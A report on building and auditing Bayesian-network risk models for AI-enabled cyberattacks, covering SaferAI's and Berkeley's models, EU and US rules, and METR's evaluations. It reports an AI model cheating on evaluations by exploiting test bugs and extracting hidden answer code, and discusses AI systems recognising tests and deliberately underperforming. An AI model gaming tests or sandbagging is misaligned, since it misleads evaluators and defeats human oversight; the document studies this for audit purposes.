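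| Groups of about ten people | One third | about 200 | Assumption |
| Those that target companies of this size | 40% | 80 | Assumption, close to an industry report's 39% of victims |
| Those that both steal and encrypt data | 40% | 32 | One source among several that conflict |
| Those that break in through software flaws | 29% | about 10 | Industry survey |

This is a good record because a reader can dispute every line, and the first line is the most open to dispute. Murray and colleagues estimate that there are about 80 ransomware operators, but their calculation includes only eight. If the other 72 averaged ten affiliates each, they would add 720 and roughly double the final figure. The published range of 1 to 40 attackers doesn't allow for this, because both ends are calculated from the same 700.

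The next factor, attempts per attacker per year, has a more obvious problem. Murray and colleagues calculate from the time each attack takes that a group could manage about 150 attempts a year, which they call the "realistic operational capacity limit". They then combine this with an estimate of 350 based on historical data, and settle on 200 as the most likely value and 500 as the upper end. Both values exceed the limit, so either the limit is too low or the estimate is too high.

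Errors like these greatly affect the estimated damage in dollars. They affect the relative increase less, because a baseline that is twice as high as it should be mostly cancels out if the experts scale their estimates to it. This is one reason to trust the relative increase more than the dollar totals.

The step from the baseline to the number of attackers with AI help rests on expert opinion, so a reviewer can weigh the arguments but has no count to check. Some experts thought that AI would bring in new groups, while others argued that skill isn't the main obstacle, because operators vet their affiliates and LockBit demanded a deposit of one bitcoin.

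### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. The estimates rose further for an AI system that could solve every benchmark task.

Risk appeared to fall in the two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could slow or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also attribute part of the fall to how these experts stated their uncertainty.

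They fit a Beta distribution to each probability, since it can't go below 0 or above 1. For quantities they use a related distribution called PERT, whose mean depends on the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline for a quantity has limits of 1 and 40 and a most likely value of 10, which gives a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI makes no difference and repeats the 10, but with narrower limits of 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10. If this happened to all three quantities in the formula (attackers, attempts and damage), the expected damage would drop by 59% although nobody's best guess had changed. The same effect may make the increase in the other seven scenarios look smaller than it is.

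No single factor explains the increases. Murray and colleagues attribute them to each factor according to how many times it grows, so if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the damage, the damage would account for two-thirds of the increase. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, and the largest one varied by scenario. All four factors contribute similar amounts of uncertainty to the total, so better data on just one would narrow the result only a little. The human experts, though, disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the task.

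All nine models assume that attackers can use the AI system without restrictions and that defenders don't adapt. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### How the steps depend on one another

The formula multiplies the steps' probabilities, which is correct only if each is conditional on all the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues ask experts to condition each step on just the previous one. They argue that this is equivalent, which is true provided that "the previous step succeeded" means that all the earlier ones did too.

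An expert who considers only whether the previous step succeeded would give a different answer. Suppose an attack has six steps and attackers differ in skill, as in the misuse example. A fifth are skilled and succeed at each step 30% of the time, while the rest succeed 5% of the time. The chance of success is 0.10 at the first step and, given only that the previous step succeeded, 0.20 at each later step. The estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds is then 0.10 × 0.20⁵, or about 0.3 in 10,000. The correct answer is about 1.5 in 10,000, because an attacker who has passed several steps is almost certainly skilled. The shortcut would therefore underestimate the chance by a factor of between four and five, so a reviewer needs the exact wording of the question the expert was asked.

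Murray and colleagues add that conditioning on the benchmark score captures some of the dependence between steps. It captures the part that comes from the AI system's abilities. The attacker's skill and the strength of the target's defences also affect several steps, but the network has no node for either within a scenario.

The four main factors may also depend on one another. Several human experts thought that AI would help weaker groups most. Suppose ten groups that succeed in 11% of attempts are joined by ten new ones that succeed in 5%. If an expert counts the new groups but leaves the success rate at 11%, the model overstates the number of successful attacks by more than a third. The sampling method does not correct this. It takes all the estimates in each run from a single expert, so that an expert who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout the run.

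Murray and colleagues warn that the network's simplified structure prevents its use for general inference, such as working out how likely one step is given that another succeeded. This kind of updating is the main advantage of a Bayesian network over a fault tree. The SaferAI models use the diagram and notation of a network, but in use they are closer to multiplying uncertain inputs.

### When an AI system solves every task

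Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks that AI hadn't yet mastered, but models were already solving more of Cybench's tasks. GPT-4o scored 12.5% in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet later reached about 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks its developer could run. On BountyBench, the five solved tasks came from an older system because the public leaderboard had no results for newer ones. Developers have since released stronger models, so "state of the art" in these results means as of October 2025.

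Once an AI system can solve the hardest task, the benchmark node is at its highest state. The network would give the same risk estimate for that system and a far more capable successor, so a developer could truthfully report that the estimate hadn't changed.

The choice of experts affects the result more as AI systems approach the benchmark ceiling. The gap between the human and simulated estimates widens as the tasks get harder, and the human experts are least certain about AI that solves every task. Replacing the benchmarks with harder ones would make it possible to measure some further progress, but the experts would have to repeat their estimates for every new task.

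### The Berkeley threshold network

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the limits that AI companies have set for themselves. Many of these limits depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", but a few contain numbers. The company Magic, for example, set its limit at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds that use probabilities, and propose a Bayesian network to estimate how close an AI system is to crossing one.

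Their sample threshold is crossed if AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or if the threat landscape shifts in a "rapid or dramatic" way. They admit that this wording keeps some of the vagueness they criticise. To make the threshold measurable, they break it into variables for attack and defence. In their phishing example, the AI system's command of language and the company's email filter are among the factors that affect whether an employee opens a malicious email.

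The quantified part consists of findings that could inform such a network. In one cited experiment, a fully automated phishing campaign got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as campaigns by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI system detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. An industry group also recorded a 311% rise in phishing attacks between mid-2020 and mid-2025.

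These figures need more work before they can be used in the network. The 54% measures clicks, but the network's outcome is opening the email, which has to happen first and is therefore at least as likely. Multiplying the 54% by the 2.75% of messages that the detector misses, to estimate that 1.5% of emails succeed, would assume that the messages that fool the detector are no more likely than others to fool people. This is the same mistake as treating the filter and the review in the misuse example as independent. The 311% rise has many possible causes, so entering all of it as the effect of AI would be wrong.

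Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. SaferAI's expert mapping is one attempt at this step. Jackson and colleagues also don't say what probability would be intolerable, which they consider a question for society rather than statistics. They propose validating networks by adapting the tests of Pitchforth and Mengersen, for instance by checking whether a network given earlier data would have predicted a known AI-assisted campaign. This test would be fair only if the network's designers had not built it around that campaign.

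Their argument against the alternatives is weaker than their argument for networks. They describe fault trees as too static for AI systems that keep changing, but an analyst can recalculate a tree with new inputs as easily as a network. Both need a new structure when a new kind of attack appears. They also say that Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random sampling) typically needs historical data, but SaferAI's models use it to sample from expert estimates within a Bayesian network.

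### What an outsider could rebuild

| | SaferAI's cyber models | Berkeley threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | A diagram of the ransomware model, and short descriptions of all nine | An example diagram for phishing |
| Numbers | The ransomware model's baseline with its sources, and the simulated experts' estimates of AI's effect on it | Findings from earlier studies, still to be turned into probabilities |
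| Expert answers | Summaries of the arguments for each factor | Not yet collected |
| Code and prompts | Promised in December 2025 for later release | Small trial networks mentioned, without details |

An outsider could probably rebuild the simulated version of the ransomware model from the report. Rebuilding the human version would require each expert's separate answers, because the method samples one expert at a time and a summary loses the links between each expert's estimates. The short descriptions of the other eight scenarios give a reader enough to criticise the choice of scenario but not to recalculate anything.

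### Biological weapons and loss of control

SaferAI intends its method to cover biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but had tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. The baseline would need changes for each of the other harms. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the baseline. They also describe estimates by Righetti and Halstead of how much the chance of a deliberate epidemic would rise if, for example, AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Such a calculation links one measurable ability to one harm, and a reviewer could examine it as a short fault tree.

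Loss of control is harder to fit into the six steps. The scenarios begin with a human attacker, but in loss of control the AI system itself would be the source of the harm. The baseline risk without capable AI would also be zero, so multiplying it would still give zero. Murray and colleagues face the same problem with cyberattacks that nobody has yet attempted, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant, and note that analysts would then have to justify absolute numbers instead of a relative change.

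## What an auditor of a frontier AI risk network needs to see

Outsiders can rebuild only part of the published frontier AI risk models. An auditor with legal powers could ask for more, but the main laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to describe their assessments and results, and leave the choice of risk model to them.

### Who may ask

The European Commission has the widest powers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which they can do by following the European Commission's (2025) code of practice. The code is voluntary, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, obtaining access to models or recalling them.

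The code requires risk modelling but does not specify a type of model. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the code, defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. Providers also have to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but a rating such as "moderate" is enough. A fault tree, a Bayesian network or a model without any numbers could therefore meet the requirement.

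The glossary also defines the state of the art as work that "goes beyond best practice", so novelty counts in a method's favour under the EU code. The NRC's guide for reactors, by contrast, lists novel methods among the reasons for a closer review. The EU definition may help Bayesian networks a little, although a developer could equally use it to argue for a new kind of fault tree.

The code also requires independent external evaluators to test the AI model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider is exempt only if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Testing the model is separate from checking the calculation that turns test results into a risk estimate. For the risk management process as a whole, the code requires internal assurance, and external assurance only "as appropriate".

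California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and whether outside evaluators took part. Disclosing this in the system card, the document a company publishes with each model, is enough, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, according to the legislature's digest on CalMatters. The law defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but doesn't require developers to calculate a probability. It also doesn't require an outside audit or favor any kind of risk model.

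New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models", April 2026). In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues describe it as requiring large developers to disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, and to report critical safety incidents. On that description, developers don't have to estimate probabilities or use a particular type of risk model. An auditor would also have to check newer state legislation for further duties, including Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 laws on auditing.

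The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can see the most. Providers must give it a report on each model by the time of release, redacted only where national security laws require it. The report must include "a description of the results" of the risk modelling, which could be a few paragraphs. However, providers must keep a record of their key decisions and be ready to justify their choice of a state-of-the-art method, so the AI Office could ask a provider why it used a network instead of a fault tree.

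### The audit file

None of these rules specifies what a file on a risk network should contain. The table shows a possible file for the misuse network, using invented evidence. It assumes that the developer won't release an AI system if more than 3% of misuse attempts would get past both checks.

| Item | Entry for the misuse network |
|---|---|
| Decision served | Release with the current filter and review, if the risk per attempt is no more than 0.03 |
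| Scope | Attempts through the company's own service; leaves out stolen copies of the AI system and misuse by staff |
| Reason for an arrow | Skill affects the filter's misses: in staged tests, professionals got past it six times as often as novices |
| Reason for a missing arrow | The filter doesn't affect which attempts reach the reviewers: service logs show that they receive all of them |
| Source of a table entry | 0.30: professionals got past filter version 4 in 60 of 200 attempts in March |
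| Version history | April: share of skilled attackers raised from 0.15 to 0.20 after a survey of banned accounts; result rose from 0.016 to 0.020 |
| Sensitivity results | The risk reaches the limit if the share of skilled attackers is 0.31; it is 0.10 if reviewers see only flagged accounts |
| Recomputation files | The network in an open format, test cases with their results, and the software version |
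| Objection and reply | Objection: the same testers measured both miss rates. Reply: a second team repeated the review test and got 0.34 |

The first entry matters because companies set different kinds of limits. The Berkeley threshold paper by Jackson and colleagues lists several. Google's covers AI that helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and a network could estimate that harm. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that can, for example, automate whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets, and tests could show whether a model has that ability without using a network. An auditor should check that the network calculates the same quantity as the limit it is used to check.

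The decision also determines which errors are tolerable. The workshop paper suggests that a model used to enforce a limit may need cautious, upper-bound estimates, while a lower-bound estimate may be good enough for choosing between safeguards. It also suggests that agreement between different models about which safeguard helps most may matter more than the accuracy of either. That is reasonable for choosing a safeguard but much less so for enforcing a limit, because two methods can agree on the best option but not on the probabilities, as the Brazilian software study showed.

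Adding an omitted route to harm can only raise the estimated risk, so an auditor can learn from the scope entry whether the result is a lower bound. Murray and colleagues say that models for release decisions must represent a sufficiently large part of the possible risks, but the workshop participants knew of no objective test for "sufficient". An auditor can at least ask which routes the developer considered and rejected, and why.

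Nobody could justify every missing arrow, since even a network of 20 variables may have 165 of them. Fault tree analysts face a similar problem, and search for common causes by labelling components with their manufacturer, location and maintenance. A network's developer could label each safeguard with the AI system it runs on, its training data, the team that built it and the people who tested it. If two safeguards share a label but have no arrow or common parent between them, the file should explain why not. It should also justify any missing arrow that an expert has disputed, or that would push the result past the limit if added.

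The attacker's side needs similar labels. According to the workshop paper, an AI system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection, so estimates for those two steps shouldn't be independent without a reason. But the paper also warns that modelling such connections can introduce new numbers that are too uncertain to make the modelling worthwhile. In that case, the developer could leave the arrow out and report how much a plausible one would change the result.

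Reviewers' objections are the easiest part of the file to neglect and perhaps the most useful to a later auditor. A reply citing a new test is more useful than one reporting that the experts were comfortable with the original figure, and the auditor can start with any objections that were never answered.

### One parameter from end to end

A number in the table may be only indirectly connected to its source. Suppose the share of skilled attackers in the misuse network depends on the AI system, because a capable system helps novices do what once took a professional. The developer chooses the time horizon from METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems, as the key risk indicator. A 50% time horizon of ten hours means the system succeeds half the time on software tasks that take people ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*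 (2026) stresses that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the system itself runs.

The developer asks three experts how many of every 100 attempts would come from people who do as well as the professional testers, if the AI system had a given time horizon. Their invented answers, as shares, are:

| Time horizon | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 hours | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
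| 8 to 40 hours | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 40 to 160 hours | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Over 160 hours | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

METR (2026) published its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the AI system extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's result depends on what it does with these attempts, and so does the risk estimate:

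| Attempts with cheating count as | Time horizon (95% interval) | Share of skilled attackers | Both checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 0.30 | 0.029 |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | 0.40 | 0.038 |

The developer could release the system under the first two rules but not the third. Under the second rule, the risk ranges from 0.020 to 0.038 across the interval of horizons, so the limit falls within that range. The result also depends on the choice of expert, since the third expert's answer alone would put the risk at 0.038 with a horizon of 71 hours.

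The right rule for scoring attempts that cheat depends on what the parameter stands for. If it stands for the ability to finish long software projects honestly, an attempt that extracts the answer is no evidence of success. In the misuse network, though, some of the cheating may be evidence of the relevant skill, because someone trying to get past a filter looks for the same kind of loophole. An auditor should expect the developer to justify its rule in terms of the variable, and not only by saying that it is METR's standard rule.

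METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. A developer could reflect this uncertainty by giving each band a probability, say 0.5 for 8 to 40 hours, 0.3 for 40 to 160 and 0.2 for anything longer. The average share is then 0.27 and the risk 0.026, with a one in five chance that the risk is 0.038. A network can carry this uncertainty through the calculation, but the three probabilities are new judgements and also need a source.

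A complete record for this parameter would contain:

| Link in the trail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Probability | Share of skilled attackers, with the band or weights used |
| Expert answers | The exact question, the three separate answers and the date |
| Evaluation | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 set of software tasks |
| Model version | The final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, or the "railfree" version that METR also received |
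| Tools | METR's ReAct program for running AI agents, and the instructions it gave |
| Attempts | The number for each task, and how many involved cheating |
| Scoring rule | How METR detected cheating and how it counted those attempts |
| Date | When METR ran the tests, and when it published them |
| Re-estimation | The events that would make the number out of date |

METR's published summary supplies many of these entries, but not the number of attempts or how many involved cheating. The instructions matter because METR believes their wording can change how often a model cheats. The EU code requires some of this information. A provider's report must explain how it scored each evaluation and include at least five random samples of the AI system's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. If one attempt in ten involved cheating, five random samples would contain no example of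 it 59% of the time.

If a language model stood in for the experts, the file should name the model. The workshop paper warns of circularity when the system supplying the estimates is the same kind as the one being assessed. The auditor could ask the developer to repeat the estimation with another company's model, though the two models may share much of their training data.

The last entry in the record tells the developer when to start again. Workshop participants generally preferred to update a risk model when the evidence changes instead of on fixed dates alone, and the EU code gives similar examples of events that should prompt a new report. For the share of skilled attackers, they would include:

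- METR publishes a new measurement, or changes the way it detects cheating;
- the developer trains the AI system further, gives it new tools or lets it use more computing power;
- an incident or near miss shows novices getting past the checks as often as professionals.

The code also requires providers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This is a sensible backstop, because attackers may gradually get better at using an AI system without any single event to prompt a review. Outcomes that contradict the risk model can also prompt a review. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage when the yearly figures show no change.

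The workshop participants wanted developers to keep a register of the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for each assumption and the modellers' confidence in it. People who monitor threat reports, incident databases and the logs of an AI service could then see which assumptions a new event affects. This depends on access to the logs, and the company that holds them may not maintain the risk model.

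### Secret and hazardous inputs

Some of this material could help an attacker. A network about biological weapons might show which step AI helps with most, and the filter's miss rates would help anyone trying to get past it. Workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the broad findings and trusted technical bodies get the detailed scenarios and numbers. European law already works roughly like this, since providers may remove sensitive material from the summaries they publish but not from the reports they send to the AI Office. California also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

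Some participants suggested that a model's structure is often more useful to outsiders than its raw numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to reuse. Outsiders could check the structure for missing causes, but they couldn't judge the result from it, because the same structure can give very different risks with different numbers.

A developer could also hide part of a network and publish only its output. This is safe when the hidden part affects the rest through a single variable. If the developer hides the attacker's skill, an auditor can't recalculate the risk from the two checks' miss rates alone, so the developer would also have to publish the probability that both checks miss. A fault tree has a small advantage here, because its beta factor of 0.12 shows how much the checks fail together without revealing anything about the attackers.

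An auditor with full access should then publicly confirm which parts were withheld, who else has seen them, and that the published output follows from them. Otherwise readers can't tell whether anyone has checked the withheld parts.

### AI systems that recognise tests

An AI system may behave differently if there are signs it is being tested. The EU code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. If a system underperforms in tests, the key risk indicator will be too low, and repeating the test may not correct it.

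Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI system has a dangerous ability. A test finds the ability 90% of the time if the system performs normally, and never reports an ability that isn't there. After one clean result, the probability that the system has the ability falls to 4%. Now suppose that one capable system in five recognises tests and underperforms in all of them:

| Clean results | Ability present, if no system underperforms | Ability present, if one capable system in five does |
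|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 11% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 8% |

More tests of the same kind would never bring the second figure much below 8%, because recognising tests is a common cause that makes all of them fail. A network can include it as a parent of every test result, and a fault tree as a common-cause event. The auditor should check whether it is included, then ask where the one-in-five figure came from.

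METR had access to the system's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, which can contain signs that it has recognised a test. But METR warns that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection, and says testers can't settle this before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Until they have that access, the estimate of how often a system underperforms will rest mostly on judgement, so the file should also include the network's result with a higher estimate.

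### Safeguards that change after the estimate

A risk estimate applies to a particular set of safeguards, which a developer may change within days of the audit. Suppose the developer loosens the filter to reduce false alarms, and the miss rate for skilled attackers rises from 0.30 to 0.33. The risk then rises by less than a tenth, from 0.020 to 0.022. After six such changes, none of which looks important on its own, the risk is 0.031, which is above the limit.

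The EU code requires a developer to finish a new assessment before releasing a deliberate change to a model only if the change materially undermines the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it does. To catch small changes that add up, the version history should compare the current safeguards with those in both the previous version and the last full assessment.

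A change can also make the network's structure wrong. If the developer replaces the human reviewers with the AI system that already runs the filter, the review may miss nearly everything the filter misses. The risk could then approach 0.10, even if the new reviewer outperforms the old ones when tested alone. A developer who updated only the review's miss rate would report an improvement. The labels that identify which safeguards share an AI system would show the auditor that the network needs a new arrow.

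### What outside reviewers have seen

METR's reviews of OpenAI's models show how much access an outside reviewer can get. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its coding software, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. It also shared other benchmark scores and information about incidents inside the company. METR concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and development and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

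This is much more than the public sees, but the review didn't trace a probability from a risk model back to its source. METR says it concentrated on what the model could do, and only partly on whether its behaviour was safe. In an earlier review, METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement and gave it a time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes. A risk network could use such a figure as an input, but someone else would have to check the steps from the figure to the harm.

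METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both publications. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says that both sides informally understood this approval as a check for confidential material, and that METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of it. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

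The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one that reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control. Under the code, providers also generally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days when outsiders test models already on the market. A similar limit on developers' right to approve pre-release reviews would make those reviews more credible, because readers of a reassuring review would know that the company couldn't have suppressed a critical one. Developers would lose little, since they would still have time to remove trade secrets.

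### Who should build the model and who should check it

Some workshop participants thought that AI developers should produce at least the baseline risk model, and that outside evaluators should then validate, challenge or extend it using their own information. American reactor operators and the NRC divide the work similarly. The developer knows the system and its safeguards best, but also has the most to gain from a low risk estimate.

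The participants also thought that an organisation shouldn't sell services to a developer and later audit the same work. The workshop paper suggests further research on assigning auditors at random, so that developers can't choose lenient ones, and on giving reviewers a reason to find faults. Both ideas need enough qualified people, and the participants noted that few experts understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur. Random assignment may therefore not be practical yet for subjects such as biological weapons.

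The participants wanted legal protection for organisations that disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has fixed it. Without it, a developer might not record an objection that could later appear in court. They also pointed to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which began because airlines were reluctant to give safety data directly to their regulator. A similar body for AI could collect reports of near misses, which modellers need to test the intermediate nodes of a network.

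Regulators will also need staff who can read these files. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and said they had written the rules assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. If each company submitted a few networks, a unit of that size could probably examine them closely, provided that some of its staff had experience building networks as well as testing AI models.
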